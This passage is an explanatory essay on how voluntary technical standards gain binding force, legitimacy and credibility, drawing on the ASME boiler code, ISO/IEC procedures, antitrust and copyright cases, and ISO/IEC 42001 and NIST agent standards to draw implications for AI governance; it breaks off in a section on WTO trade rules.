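# How Technical Safety Standards Gain Authority, and What That Implies for AI

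## What a technical standard is and why anyone obeys it

A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements or methods for a product, process or organisation, and is voluntary unless something else makes it binding. Standards cover such things as the strength of plate glass and how mobile phones connect to a network. Committees made up mostly of engineers, company staff and officials write them. These committees cannot fine anyone or shut a factory, but firms still follow many of their standards. Graz, in *Global Norms in the Twenty-First Century*, cites a study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which estimated that standards and related regulations affect up to 80 per cent of world trade.

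AI developers and governments are now writing safety norms for AI, many of them voluntary at first. How much those norms will matter depends on what makes people follow a document that has no legal force when they would rather ignore it.

### Three terms from trade law

The usual definitions come from the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which is part of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* and has been in force since 1995. A technical regulation is a mandatory document that lays down product characteristics or their related processes and production methods. A standard is a voluntary document, approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use". Either may deal only with terminology, symbols or labels. Conformity assessment is any procedure used, directly or indirectly, to determine whether a product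 meets the relevant requirements. It includes sampling, testing, inspection and accreditation, which is the formal recognition that a body is competent to test or certify others.

The line between regulation and standard concerns legal status and has nothing to do with content. A page on the wall thickness of a pressure vessel is a standard while engineers use it by choice. The identical page becomes part of a technical regulation once a legislature orders manufacturers to follow it. The negotiators drew the line there deliberately. In the glossary that ISO and IEC, two of the main international standards organisations, publish for their own use, a standard may be mandatory or voluntary. The WTO text borrows that glossary in general but reserves the word "standard" for voluntary documents. It also covers documents that nobody reached by consensus, although the international bodies themselves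 work that way. (Consensus here means general agreement without sustained objection from an important interest, which is less than unanimity.)

Many things that work like standards fall outside the treaty's definition. Graz arranges standards along a line from public to private. At the public end are specifications that the state has made law. Next come official bodies such as ISO and IEC, which admit one national member per country, and then private associations of engineers and manufacturers. Further along are consortia of leading firms, which can often agree on a specification in less than a year. At the private end, a single company controls a product that everyone else's products have to fit. Graz's example is Microsoft's Windows. Specifications of this sort are de facto standards, which most of a market uses although no law or formal body requires it. An AI developer's frontier safety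 framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It also starts out at the private end, since the developer writes it and nobody else has to approve it.

### Binding, legitimate, credible

In the treaty, "mandatory" means required by law. Firms are also compelled in other ways, so a wider term, "binding", is useful. A standard is binding when someone else can penalize those who depart from it, whether through a fine, a lost sale, a refused connection or damages. It is legitimate when those affected accept that the body setting it has the right to do so. It is credible when there are good grounds for believing that following it reduces harm. People constantly confuse these properties, most often by assuming that a standard must work because everybody uses it.

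Under the Clean Development Mechanism of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, rich countries could meet part of their emission targets through projects in developing countries, such as a hydropower station in Hubei, China, that was to replace power from thermal plants. *Can Non-State Certification Systems Bolster State-Centered Efforts to Promote Sustainable Development* (Levin, Cashore and Koppell, 2009) describes the Gold Standard, a private certificate for such projects. Its assessors look at matters that the mechanism tended to neglect, such as biodiversity and benefits to the host country.

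A carbon-credit label can be binding, legitimate or credible without being the other two. If a large buyer took only credits with the label, developers without it would lose sales. The label would therefore bind them, even if they resented the organisation behind it and nobody had ever checked whether labelled projects did more good. The label would be legitimate but not binding or credible if developers, host governments and campaigners all accepted the organisation's right to set the test, but buyers paid the same for unlabelled credits and there was no evidence on results. It would be credible but not binding or legitimate if field measurements showed that labelled projects spare habitats and cut emissions, but no buyer asked for the label and host governments regarded it as foreign meddling.

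The Clean Development Mechanism shows that these properties don't always occur together. States had agreed to it by treaty, and a project that did not qualify earned no credits. But critics cited by Levin and colleagues complained that its rules defined "additionality" too loosely. Additionality is the condition that a cut in emissions would not have happened anyway. If the test for it is weak, business-as-usual projects earn credits and there may be no net reduction, even when governments have consented to the rules and credits can be withheld.

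### Why a plug standard needs no inspector

How much outside force a standard needs depends on who gains from following it. A kettle maker gains by fitting the common plug, because customers need one that fits their sockets. But when a manufacturer pays for a safety measure, the whole benefit may go to strangers. In *International "Standards" and International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal use game theory to describe this contrast: network effects, where a product becomes more valuable as more people use a matching one, create a coordination problem, while traditional externalities such as pollution have the structure of a prisoners' dilemma.

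Suppose two firms each earn $3 million if they choose the same plug and nothing if they choose different ones. Once one firm chooses plug A, the other does best by choosing A too, and neither has any reason to cheat afterwards.

Now each firm has the option of a safety measure that costs it $2 million. Each firm's measure helps spare the whole trade the bad name that follows an accident, which is worth $1.5 million to that firm and $1.5 million to its rival. If both pay, each gains $1 million overall. If only one pays, it loses $0.5 million and its rival gains $1.5 million. Each firm does better by not paying, whatever its rival does, so neither pays and both miss out on the $1 million. Firms in this position may well ask for a rule with a penalty attached. If the benefit goes entirely to people outside the trade, neither firm wants the measure, and the pressure has to come from somewhere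 else.

The contrast has exceptions. Firms fight over whose plug becomes the common one, and a dominant company may profit from keeping its product incompatible. Buyers, meanwhile, may be willing to pay for a safety feature if they can recognise it and it protects them.

For the hard case, in which the firm bears the cost and gets none of the benefit, the condition for obedience is short. Let *c* be the cost of complying, *p* the chance of being caught for not complying, and *S* the sanction that follows. A firm that cares only about profit, and that values a risk at its average cost, sets a certain loss of *c* against an expected loss of *p* × *S*. It complies when

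*p* × *S* > *c*

With *c* = $2 million and *p* = 0.25, the sanction must exceed 2 ÷ 0.25 = $8 million. A fine of $6 million, three times the cost of compliance, would not be enough, because the expected loss is only $1.5 million and the firm saves $500,000 on average by not complying. Better checking can replace heavier penalties. If inspectors catch half of all violators, the threshold falls to $4 million. If they catch one in a hundred, it rises to $200 million, and a fine that large cannot deter a firm that has less than $200 million to lose.

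*S* can be a fine, a lost contract or an award of damages. The formula also covers the plug if we add *b*, the firm's own gain from complying. The condition then becomes *b* + *p* × *S* > *c*. For a compatibility standard, *b* alone usually exceeds *c*, so the firm complies even when *p* is zero.

### Why firms accept a rule that nobody forces on them

Few standards bodies command sanctions on that scale, so most depend heavily on firms complying because they think they ought to. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argues that legitimacy matters to global institutions because coercion and inducements are often unavailable or costly. Bernstein defines political legitimacy as "the acceptance and justification of shared rule by a community". People who accept an institution's authority in this sense let its decision replace their own evaluation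 of the case. A firm that weighs every clause afresh and keeps the ones that suit it is treating the standard as advice rather than accepting its authority.

Scholars writing about states and the European Union offer three main grounds for such acceptance. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, draws two of them from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy rests on participation, meaning that decisions should express the preferences of those they bind. Output legitimacy rests on results, meaning that decisions should serve the common interest by dealing with problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot solve. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds "throughput", which depends on whether the process between the two is efficient, accountable, transparent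 and open to consultation. For a standards committee, input legitimacy depends on who had a seat, throughput on how fairly the committee handled drafts and objections, and output legitimacy on whether products that meet the standard do people less harm.

These can conflict. Scharpf argues that consensus is very strong on the input side, since whoever has consented cannot claim damages, but that seeking it may prevent any effective solution when preferences conflict. A safety committee on which every manufacturer can in effect veto a proposal could easily agree on a text that protects nobody. Schmidt is more hopeful and thinks that improvements in one respect can reinforce the others. Governments can break a deadlock by taking a majority vote and enforcing the result, but private associations mostly cannot. Scharpf observes that an association's power over its members depends on voluntary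 compliance or else operates "in the shadow of the state", whose laws and enforcement the association needs when members refuse to comply.

Standards bodies look weakest on participation. According to Graz, people take part because they have a particular professional interest, not by universal right, and the bodies work largely beyond the reach of democratic institutions. How much this weakens their legitimacy probably depends on the subject. Graz notes that standards range from physical measures, which hardly anyone disputes, to societal values such as health and safety, which are always open to dispute. Bernstein likewise rejects any fixed list of criteria for legitimacy, since the requirements depend on the community affected and the norms already established in a field. Private environmental and social schemes have faced far stricter democratic demands than private economic ones. Outsiders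 are less likely to demand a say in the specification of a screw thread than in a standard that sets how much risk the public should bear, as AI safety standards are likely to do.

A private scheme has to build this acceptance from nothing. *Can non-state global governance be legitimate?* (Bernstein and Cashore, 2007) examines certification schemes that track responsibly produced goods along the supply chain. Levin and colleagues retell its account in three phases. In the first, a scheme attracts firms that already meet most of its criteria, along with some that campaigners have shamed or boycotted. Other firms stay out, and the label serves a niche market.

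To expand the scheme, the organisers have to win over firms for which compliance costs more. Since customers pay little or no premium, the organisers must relax the requirements, at least at first. If they refuse, industry associations may set up rival standards, as happened in forestry, where this type of certification began in 1993. The rival standards may then drift apart or converge, some firms may try to leave, or a government may end the scheme by regulating. If the scheme survives, it reaches the last phase, in which business, environmental and social groups treat it as the proper place to settle their disputes.

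The organisers win support by asking for less, so the standard may gain legitimacy but lose credibility. Levin and colleagues argue that the Gold Standard followed a different path, because it certified only projects that were already eligible under the Kyoto Protocol and filled a gap that states had left. The private label and the public treaty could therefore strengthen each other's standing.

### The routes to authority

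A voluntary standard can gain authority in several ways, and more than one may apply to the same standard. Committees revise a text until no important objection remains, as American mechanical engineers did with their boiler code. Legislatures make a private standard compulsory by citing it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. EU law presumes that a firm meets certain legal requirements if it follows a harmonised standard, one written at the European Commission's request to support that law. Large buyers, insurers and dominant firms refuse to deal with those who do not comply, or charge them more. Programmers spread a specification by giving away working code that others build on. Judges consider a standard when deciding whether a firm was careful enough and who should pay for an injury. In AI, legislators have begun to turn developers' own frontier safety frameworks into legal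 duties.

The same four questions apply to each of these routes. Who writes the standard, and who has no say in it? What happens to those who ignore it, and is the likely cost more than they save? Who checks compliance, and who pays the checker? After firms adopted the standard, did harm fall more than it would have anyway?

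## Consensus committees: how agreement becomes a standard

ISO and IEC seek consensus through hundreds of committees. Individual experts draft the standards, but only countries vote, each through its national standards body. The United States member of ISO is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Countries that commit to a committee's work are its participating members, or P-members, and must vote on its drafts.

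ISO and IEC set out the stages of developing a standard in joint directives. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (2023) keeps the same sequence for information technology, which includes AI.

| Stage | What happens | Test for moving on | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A member asks for a new project | Two-thirds of the P-members voting approve, and four or five promise experts | 12-week ballot |
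| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | The group thinks the draft is ready | Months, sometimes more than a year |
| Committee | Countries comment and the group revises | The committee's leaders find consensus | 8 to 16 weeks a round |
| Enquiry | Every full member may vote | Two-thirds of P-members in favour, at most a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Approval | Members vote yes or no on the final text | The same as at enquiry | 8 weeks |
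| Publication | ISO or IEC issues the standard | None | A few weeks |

The enquiry vote is the hardest test because countries that took no part in the drafting can also vote. Under ISO's rules, a draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members (P-members) that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be negative. Suppose 30 P-members vote, 20 for a draft and 10 against, which just meets the first requirement. If 14 other countries also vote and two of them object, 12 of the 44 votes are negative. That is one more than the limit, so the draft goes back to the committee. Stopping a standard therefore takes a sizeable minority rather than a single country.

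Projects also fail earlier. ISO's *Stage codes* include outcomes for rejecting a proposal, returning a draft to its working group and deleting a project. Committees choose a target of 18, 24 or 36 months at the start, and a standard typically takes about three years from proposal to publication. Committees can skip the committee stage, and they can also skip the approval vote if the enquiry produces no technical changes.

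ANSI accredits American organisations that write standards, but writes none itself. It approves their documents as American National Standards if the organisations have followed its procedures. Anyone with a direct and material interest may take part. On a committee that writes a safety standard, no single category of interest, such as producers or users, should normally hold more than a third of the seats. The committee must publish its draft for comment and respond to objections. A majority of its members must vote, and two-thirds of those voting must approve. Anyone who thinks the committee broke the rules can appeal, first to the organisation and then to ANSI. These appeals concern procedure, so ANSI does not rule on whether a limit is safe.

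### The American boiler code

Committee rules like these developed alongside a code for steam boilers, which followed a century of explosions and failed remedies. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, describes the early history in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Between 1816 and 1848, exploding steamboats killed 2,562 people in the United States. Makers fitted safety valves, and lead plugs meant to melt when a boiler overheated. Explosions kept increasing, partly because nobody yet understood what happened inside a boiler and partly because operators had reason to override the devices to get more work done. Laws that made owners compensate victims' families failed too. A federal law of 1852 reduced steamboat accidents, though three boilers on the *Sultana* exploded in 1865 and more than 1,500 people died. The law did not cover locomotives or factory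 boilers.

Insurers began to fill that gap. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866 and now called HSB, inspected the boilers it insured and drew up specifications for building them. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* dates these "Hartford Standards" to 1888. The boiler manufacturers' association adopted them under another name a year later.

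Hartford also recorded 170 explosions, 259 deaths and 555 injuries in 1880, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. *Steam*, a handbook from the boiler maker Babcock & Wilcox, gives 198 explosions for 1887 and says many others went unrecorded. According to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), about 100,000 boilers were in service by 1890 and more than 2,000 had exploded in the decade before, which works out to at least one boiler in 500 a year on average.

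On 20 March 1905, an old backup boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. ASME's histories give the date as 10 March, but The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), which Hartford printed the following month, gives Monday the 20th. The boiler shot up through three floors and the roof, and its burning coals started fires fueled by broken gas lines. ASME's *Engineering History* reports 58 dead and 117 injured. According to ASME, the governor used his inaugural address to demand action after a second shoe-factory explosion, at Lynn in 1906. The Massachusetts Senate's *An Act To Provide For Better Protection Of Stationary Boilers Against Explosion* (1907) was among the bills that followed.

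Massachusetts appointed a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908. The rules capped cast-iron boilers at 25 pounds per square inch and covered details such as rivets. Under the statute that the Massachusetts Legislature still publishes, the board's rules have the force of law once the state has filed them. Explosions continued at first, including one at an ice company near Pittsfield that killed 17 people in December 1910, according to US Deadly Events' *Boiler explosion, Morewood Lake Ice Company, south of Pittsfield, MA*. Ohio wrote its own law in 1911, a year after three boilers burst together at a tin-plate works in Canton and killed at least 15, according to Farm Collector.

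Boiler makers now faced different rules in each state that had passed a boiler law. C. E. Gorton, who chaired a society that campaigned for uniform boiler laws, described seeing a boiler with 22 stamps to satisfy the various states. Manufacturers had their own reason to want a single code, because it would save them money.

Invention & Technology reports that Edward Meier, president of both ASME and a boiler company, proposed such a code in 1911. The committee's chairman, John Stevens, had served on the Massachusetts board. Besides Stevens, Brennan lists two boiler manufacturers, a steel producer, an insurance engineer, two professors and a mechanical engineer, but nobody who represented the people who worked beside boilers. Boiler makers had two of the eight places, which would satisfy ANSI's later rule on balance unless the steel producer is counted with them.

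The committee met plenty of resistance. Some manufacturers objected to limits on steam pressure, and railway managers wanted separate inspection rules. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. According to ASME, the first edition is dated 1914 but came out in 1915 as a book of 114 small pages.

The ASME code had no legal force until states and cities adopted it. The Maine Legislature's *LD 225*, for instance, directed a state board to follow the code and its amendments "as nearly as practicable". Cities with their own boiler inspectors, such as Chicago and Detroit, also adopted it. In 1919 inspectors from several jurisdictions formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which one of its leaders, C. O. Myers, called the enforcement body of ASME's committee. An inspector commissioned by the Board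 could check a boiler where it was made, and other states would accept the stamp. Makers paid between 25 cents and $3 to register each boiler. By 1924 the Board had commissioned 338 inspectors, and 20,000 boilers carried its stamp.

By the early 2000s, 49 states had adopted at least some sections of the code. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors was still discussing South Carolina's new boiler law in 2005. Partial adoption left gaps, and the chairman of the US Chemical Safety Board complained in ISHN's *Chemical Safety Board urges adoption of ASME Pressure Vessel Code* that eleven states did not require companies to follow the part on pressure vessels.

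### What brought the deaths down

Boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States in 1905, according to Leveson's figures for IEEE PSES. Bulk Transporter's *Boiler, Pressure Vessel Accidents Post Increase* lists 14 deaths for 2000, in a count that also covers heating boilers and unfired vessels. Deaths had plainly fallen far. Accident totals don't show this decline, because the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors counts failures of machinery, materials or people even when nothing catastrophic happens. It recorded 2,686 accidents in 2000, many times the 170 explosions of 1880.

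But those two death tolls are 95 years apart, and much else changed in between. Steel had replaced wrought iron in boiler drums before 1900. In the 1930s makers began to weld the drums and X-ray the welds, and reliable flame controls came into use. Electric motors replaced steam engines in mills and workshops, so fewer people worked next to a boiler. The code also helped spread some of the better methods, which makes its own effect harder to work out.

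Boiler explosions killed only 14 people in Britain in 1905, ten years before ASME published its boiler code in the United States. Leveson attributes the low toll to the enforcement of high standards in design, manufacture and operation. *State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes frequent demands for government action in the middle of the century, yet Parliament did not make regular examination of factory boilers compulsory until 1901. Before then, insurers and associations of steam users did much of the inspecting. Regular inspection seems to have been able to reduce deaths without a single national construction code, and the American code probably owed much of its effect to the inspectors who enforced it.

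Most accounts of the code come from ASME or the inspectors, who are proud of it. Ferguson (1987), in *Risk and the American Engineering Profession*, knew of only one historical study of codes and standards that was critical rather than promotional or ceremonial. It is reasonable to believe that the code, the state laws and the inspections together made boilers safer, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

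### How insiders capture a committee

Control over the wording of an influential code is worth money. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) arose from the boiler code. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel, a small competitor, introduced a version with a time delay and won over an important customer in 1971. John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice-president, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. The subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, worked for Hartford Steam Boiler.

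James and Hardin helped McDonnell & Miller draft a letter asking ASME whether a cut-off with a time delay was acceptable. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, as chairman, and he prepared a reply implying that a delay could be dangerous. The reply went out on ASME's stationery, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code. Hydrolevel lost sales, eventually went out of business and sued. Although ASME gained nothing from the scheme, the Supreme Court held it liable under antitrust law because Hardin and James had acted with its apparent authority. The Court reasoned that the threat of damages would make ASME watch its volunteers more closely.

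*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned industry insiders who used votes to block a change to a safety code. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code. In 1980 the code was about to permit plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. An expert panel had approved the change, which needed only a vote at the association's annual meeting. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and its allies signed up 230 new members to vote against it. Allied alone recruited 155, including sales agents and the wife of a sales director. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

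Allied had followed the association's rules. It argued that it was entitled to lobby the association as it might lobby a legislature, since states and cities routinely adopted the code as law. The Court disagreed because businesses with money at stake had cast votes in a private body, and nobody had elected them or made them answerable to the public. A jury had awarded Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, $3.8 million in lost profits, and antitrust law tripled the award.

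Both plaintiffs were competitors that could point to lost sales. Antitrust law gives a committee good reason to treat rival manufacturers fairly, but it is less useful to a member of the public who thinks the manufacturers have all agreed on too loose a limit.

### SC 42 and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC set up their AI committee, SC 42, in 2017. It has produced dozens of standards, most of them on vocabulary, governance and management (Mueller and Yoo, *Taking Standards Seriously*, 2025). The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies and routines an organisation uses to control its work on AI. A separate European committee, JTC 21, writes standards to support the EU's AI Act.

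An organisation that follows 42001 first decides which of its activities the system covers. Its leaders adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff assess the risks of the organisation's AI systems and, separately, how those systems may affect individuals and society. They then choose measures to deal with the risks. An annex lists 38 possible controls for areas such as data quality, documentation and the reporting of concerns, and the organisation has to justify any it leaves out. Afterwards, the organisation audits itself, reports to management and corrects any problems it finds.

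The standard sets no maximum error rate and prohibits no specific model capability. A boiler committee could write "25 pounds per square inch" because engineers agreed on how to measure pressure and what too much of it did. Mueller and Yoo point out that AI risks have many dimensions and are often hard to capture with simple performance measures. They add that a test for bias contains a judgement about how much discrimination is acceptable.

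Commercial interest also favors procedures over numerical limits. Suppose three developers have models that give dangerous answers to 1, 3 and 6 of every 1,000 test questions. Two of the three would fail a limit of 2, and they would keep objecting until the committee dropped it. All three can accept a duty to measure the rate, set a target and record who approved it, because each picks its own target. Procedures also apply to banks and hospitals alike, and they go out of date more slowly than numerical limits.

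Independent auditing companies, not ISO, certify organisations. They examine an organisation's documents and then its practice, and issue a certificate that usually lasts three years, with a check each year. ISO/IEC 42006, which followed in 2025, sets requirements for these auditors. Amazon Web Services announced a 42001 certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic announced one in January 2025. Totals of certified organisations vary depending on which auditors' certificates are counted, because each auditor issues its own and not all auditors are accredited. A total would also combine certificates that differ in scope, since one may cover a whole company and another a single product.

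A certificate is evidence that an organisation had the required routines and that an auditor saw them in use. The auditor does not have to test any model. Two developers can both pass even if one accepts ten times as much risk as the other, as long as each has written down its criteria and followed them. The certificate also does not show how a model behaves under attack or whether it is safer than one from an uncertified developer. Similar doubts apply to older management standards for quality and the environment, which researchers have had longer to study.

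### Standards for AI agents

AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks without waiting for instructions, have developed faster than this process. "No consensus standards yet exist for agents," wrote Schlenoff, who heads the AI standards division at NIST, the US government's measurement and standards institute, in mid-2026 (*The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives*). Schlenoff also called governance approaches designed for older, predictive AI "brittle" when applied to agents.

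NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to prepare voluntary guidelines, support shared protocols and pay for research on security. One project deals with how a computer system can identify an agent and determine on whose authority it acts. A first paper drew more than 600 emails. Many questions remain open, including how one agent may delegate powers to another. Schlenoff listed the next steps as a summary of the comments and then a project description, so a finished guide was still some way off. NIST has also begun to write "zero drafts", preliminary texts that standards committees can start from. The first two deal with testing AI and with documenting models and data.

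An ISO project approved in the month the initiative began would be published in August 2027 on the shortest track, or in early 2029 at the usual pace. Standards for chatbots would have lagged too. A three-year project that started when chatbots took off in late 2022 would have finished in late 2025, when agents had already arrived on Schlenoff's timeline.

### The case for private standards, tested

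Mueller and Yoo nevertheless argue that private consensus standards are the most promising way to govern AI. They call the approach "second-best". They argue that no institution can be quick, expert, democratic and strict all at once, so committees and governments should be compared as they really are. Companies know more about AI than officials do, and governments struggle to hire people who can earn as much as $800,000 straight after a doctorate. A firm can abandon a bad voluntary standard, but it has to obey a bad regulation until someone amends it. Standards also cross borders more easily than laws.

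Their examples show how regulation can lag behind AI. European lawmakers had to overhaul the draft AI Act after ChatGPT appeared. California's bill SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Within months of the governor's veto, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models with much less computation.

Committees may be no faster than legislatures, though. The AI Act took just over three years from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its adoption in June 2024, about as long as ISO takes to produce an ordinary standard. Mueller and Yoo concede that standards bodies recreate many of the frictions of government, because hearing everyone takes time. They also warn against haste. In the 1980s ISO planned a computer-network architecture in advance, and it lost to internet protocols that engineers had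 already tried out. The early boiler valves and plugs support that warning, since makers installed them before anyone understood why boilers exploded. But a century passed before the boiler code arrived, and thousands of people died in the meantime.

Unequal participation is the harder objection. Large companies employ people who work only on standards, which few charities or consumer groups can afford to do. Mueller and Yoo criticize ISO and IEC in particular, because independent experts can formally take part only through their national body and 42001 costs 199 Swiss francs to read. They answer that money buys influence over governments too, and that chipmakers, cloud companies, model developers and app makers want different things and so keep one another in check.

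That answer fits disputes between firms, such as the one over steel and plastic conduit. It fits less well where every firm would save money with a looser rule and outsiders would bear the harm. Mueller and Yoo themselves give the example of a committee in which civil society groups make up 15 per cent of the members. Even if most of those groups object, the other 85 per cent can declare consensus after a genuine attempt to meet the objections. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each group of participants and giving the poorer groups financial help. Giving each group a veto in this way would protect the minority but make agreement slower and rarer, and speed was one reason for preferring committees.

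Mueller and Yoo accept that complying with a standard, such as one against bias, may cost a firm money and bring it no immediate benefit. To get firms to comply, they rely on lawsuits, reputation and above all the threat that governments will regulate if firms do too little. The boiler code is good evidence that such a threat works, but Massachusetts and Ohio had already passed laws by the time the engineers published the code, and state inspectors later enforced it.

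Mueller and Yoo warn against rejecting an institution because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. Their own proposal should likewise be judged by the committees that exist, and the one that wrote ISO/IEC 42001 was not the open, well-balanced body they recommend. By that measure, their case is strongest for vocabulary and test methods, where engineers know more than officials and most firms gain from agreeing, and much weaker for deciding how much risk the public should bear.

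## Incorporation by reference: private standards written into law

States adopted ASME's boiler code by citing it, and American federal agencies do the same with thousands of private standards. The regulation names a standard and its edition and requires firms to comply, without printing the text. The Freedom of Information Act treats the cited document as if the government had published it, provided that those affected can obtain it and the Director of the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, approves the citation. Anyone who then departs from the standard breaks the regulation.

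Nina Mendelson, a law professor at the University of Michigan, reported in 2014 that federal regulations contained nearly 9,500 such citations. The number of separate standards is lower, because several rules may cite the same one.

Congress encouraged the practice in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own standard must explain why to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, defines a consensus body by much the same features that ANSI requires. The Act affects only where agencies get the technical content of their regulations, and their power to regulate must come from other laws.

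The Federal Register's rules for incorporating a standard by reference are in part 51 of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations. An agency that proposes a rule must summarise the standard and explain how people can get a copy. It must ask the Director of the Federal Register for approval at least 20 working days before it submits the final rule. The text of that rule must give the standard's title, date, edition and publisher. The Director checks that these formal requirements are met, while the agency judges whether the standard is strict enough.

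### From a crib committee to a federal ban

One side of a drop-side crib slides down so a parent can lift the baby out. When the hardware broke or came loose, a gap could open beside the mattress and trap the child. Regulators linked the design to at least 32 deaths between 2000 and 2010. ASTM International, a private standards body, already had a voluntary crib standard. Manufacturers, testing laboratories, consumer groups and government staff took part in the committee that wrote it.

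In 2008 Congress ordered the Consumer Product Safety Commission to turn the voluntary standards for cribs and other infant products into mandatory rules. Each rule had to be substantially the same as the voluntary standard, or stricter if that would reduce the risk further. In 2010 ASTM published a revised crib standard, F1169-10, which ruled out the traditional drop side and toughened the tests of slats and mattress supports. The Commission proposed in July to incorporate the standard with some changes, took comments, and issued the final rule in December. From 28 June 2011 nobody could lawfully make or sell a full-size crib that failed the standard. Hotels and nurseries had until the end of 2012 to replace theirs.

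A company that knowingly sells non-compliant cribs risks a civil penalty of up to $120,000 per crib, capped at $17.15 million for a related series of violations. At the maximum penalty, 143 cribs reach the cap. If the Commission caught one violator in four, the expected cost of even the maximum fine would be only about $4.3 million, and a large manufacturer might save that much by not complying. But the law requires an outside laboratory to test children's products before sale, which makes violations harder to hide, and violators can also face recalls and lawsuits.

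### Why the law cites an old edition

Under part 51, approval covers only the edition that the agency names. If the committee later revises its standard, the old edition remains the law until the agency amends the regulation. One reason is that the public had a chance to comment on the old edition but not on the new one. The other is that a regulation adopting every future edition in advance would let a private committee change the law by itself. That would raise a constitutional objection similar to the one in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and their miners set wages and hours for the whole industry.

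Incorporation by reference can leave the law citing outdated standards. In 1971 the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted many consensus standards at once. Its rules on flammable liquids cited the 1968 edition of ASME's pressure-vessel code and still did fifty years later, although ASME now issues a new edition every two years. OSHA mitigates the problem by not fining employers who follow a newer edition that protects workers at least as well. OMB's circular recommends that agencies review the standards they cite every three to five years.

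In 2011, Congress created a faster way to update infant product standards. When ASTM notifies the Commission of a revision, the revision becomes mandatory after 180 days unless the Commission decides within 90 days that it does not improve safety. This keeps the law up to date but shifts power to the ASTM committee, whose text takes effect if officials do nothing.

### Paying to read the law

A standards body usually owns the copyright in its documents and sells them. Once a regulation cites one, people may have to pay to find out what the law requires. Law professors and others petitioned the Office of the Federal Register in 2012 to require free online access. The Office declined, and it still lets each agency decide what counts as "reasonably available". Congress did require free access to the standards cited in pipeline safety rules, in a law passed at the end of 2011, but loosened the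 requirement two years later.

Peter Veeck, who ran a website about north Texas, bought a model building code on disk for $72 and posted it as the law of Anna and Savoy, two towns that had adopted it. The code's publisher objected. In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002), the federal appeals court that covers Texas ruled for Veeck by nine votes to six, holding that the code had entered the public domain as the law of those towns. The court distinguished the code, which the publisher had written for towns to enact, from an outside standard that a law merely refers to.

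*American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org* dealt with the latter situation. Public.Resource.Org, a small charity founded by Carl Malamud, scanned standards that federal rules had incorporated and put them online. ASTM, the National Fire Protection Association and a society of heating and cooling engineers sued in 2013. They argued that although the experts who write the standards are volunteers, sales pay for the staff, meetings and editing. They said that if sales collapsed, they would have to charge members more or rely on industry sponsors, which would make it harder for poorer groups to take part. They also pointed out that anyone could already read many of the standards free on their websites, though readers usually couldn't print or copy them.

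In 2023 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled that the charity's copying was fair use, an exception to copyright. The charity made no profit and posted the standards to tell people what the law was. It had been posting standards for 15 years, but the plaintiffs had produced no economic analysis showing that this hurt their sales, and ASTM's sales had risen. The ruling did not cancel the copyrights, and the lower court had refused to protect the posting of 32 of the 217 disputed standards because they were not the editions the regulations cited.

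Commercial copying is more contentious. In 2024 the court that had decided *Veeck* ruled for a company that sold cheap copies of electrical and other codes incorporated into Canadian law. The same year a federal judge in Philadelphia refused to order UpCodes, which publishes building codes online, to take down ASTM standards while a lawsuit continued, and ASTM appealed.

The standards bodies also turned to Congress. Under the Pro Codes Act, they would keep their copyright in incorporated standards that they let people read free online. A majority of the House of Representatives voted for the bill in July 2024, but it fell just short of the two-thirds needed under a fast-track procedure. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

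The argument about funding is serious, because a committee without money may produce a worse standard or none. But the evidence in the Washington case did not show that free copies had done such damage. Many buyers want the newest edition, and the law generally cites an older one, which may help explain why sales held up.

### Sardines and the duty to use international standards

Trade law gives some standards force between states. Under Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that writes a technical regulation must use any relevant international standard "as a basis" for it. The government is exempt if the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve the regulation's legitimate aim, for instance because of the country's climate. If a regulation pursues an aim such as safety and follows the international standard, the WTO presumes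 that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

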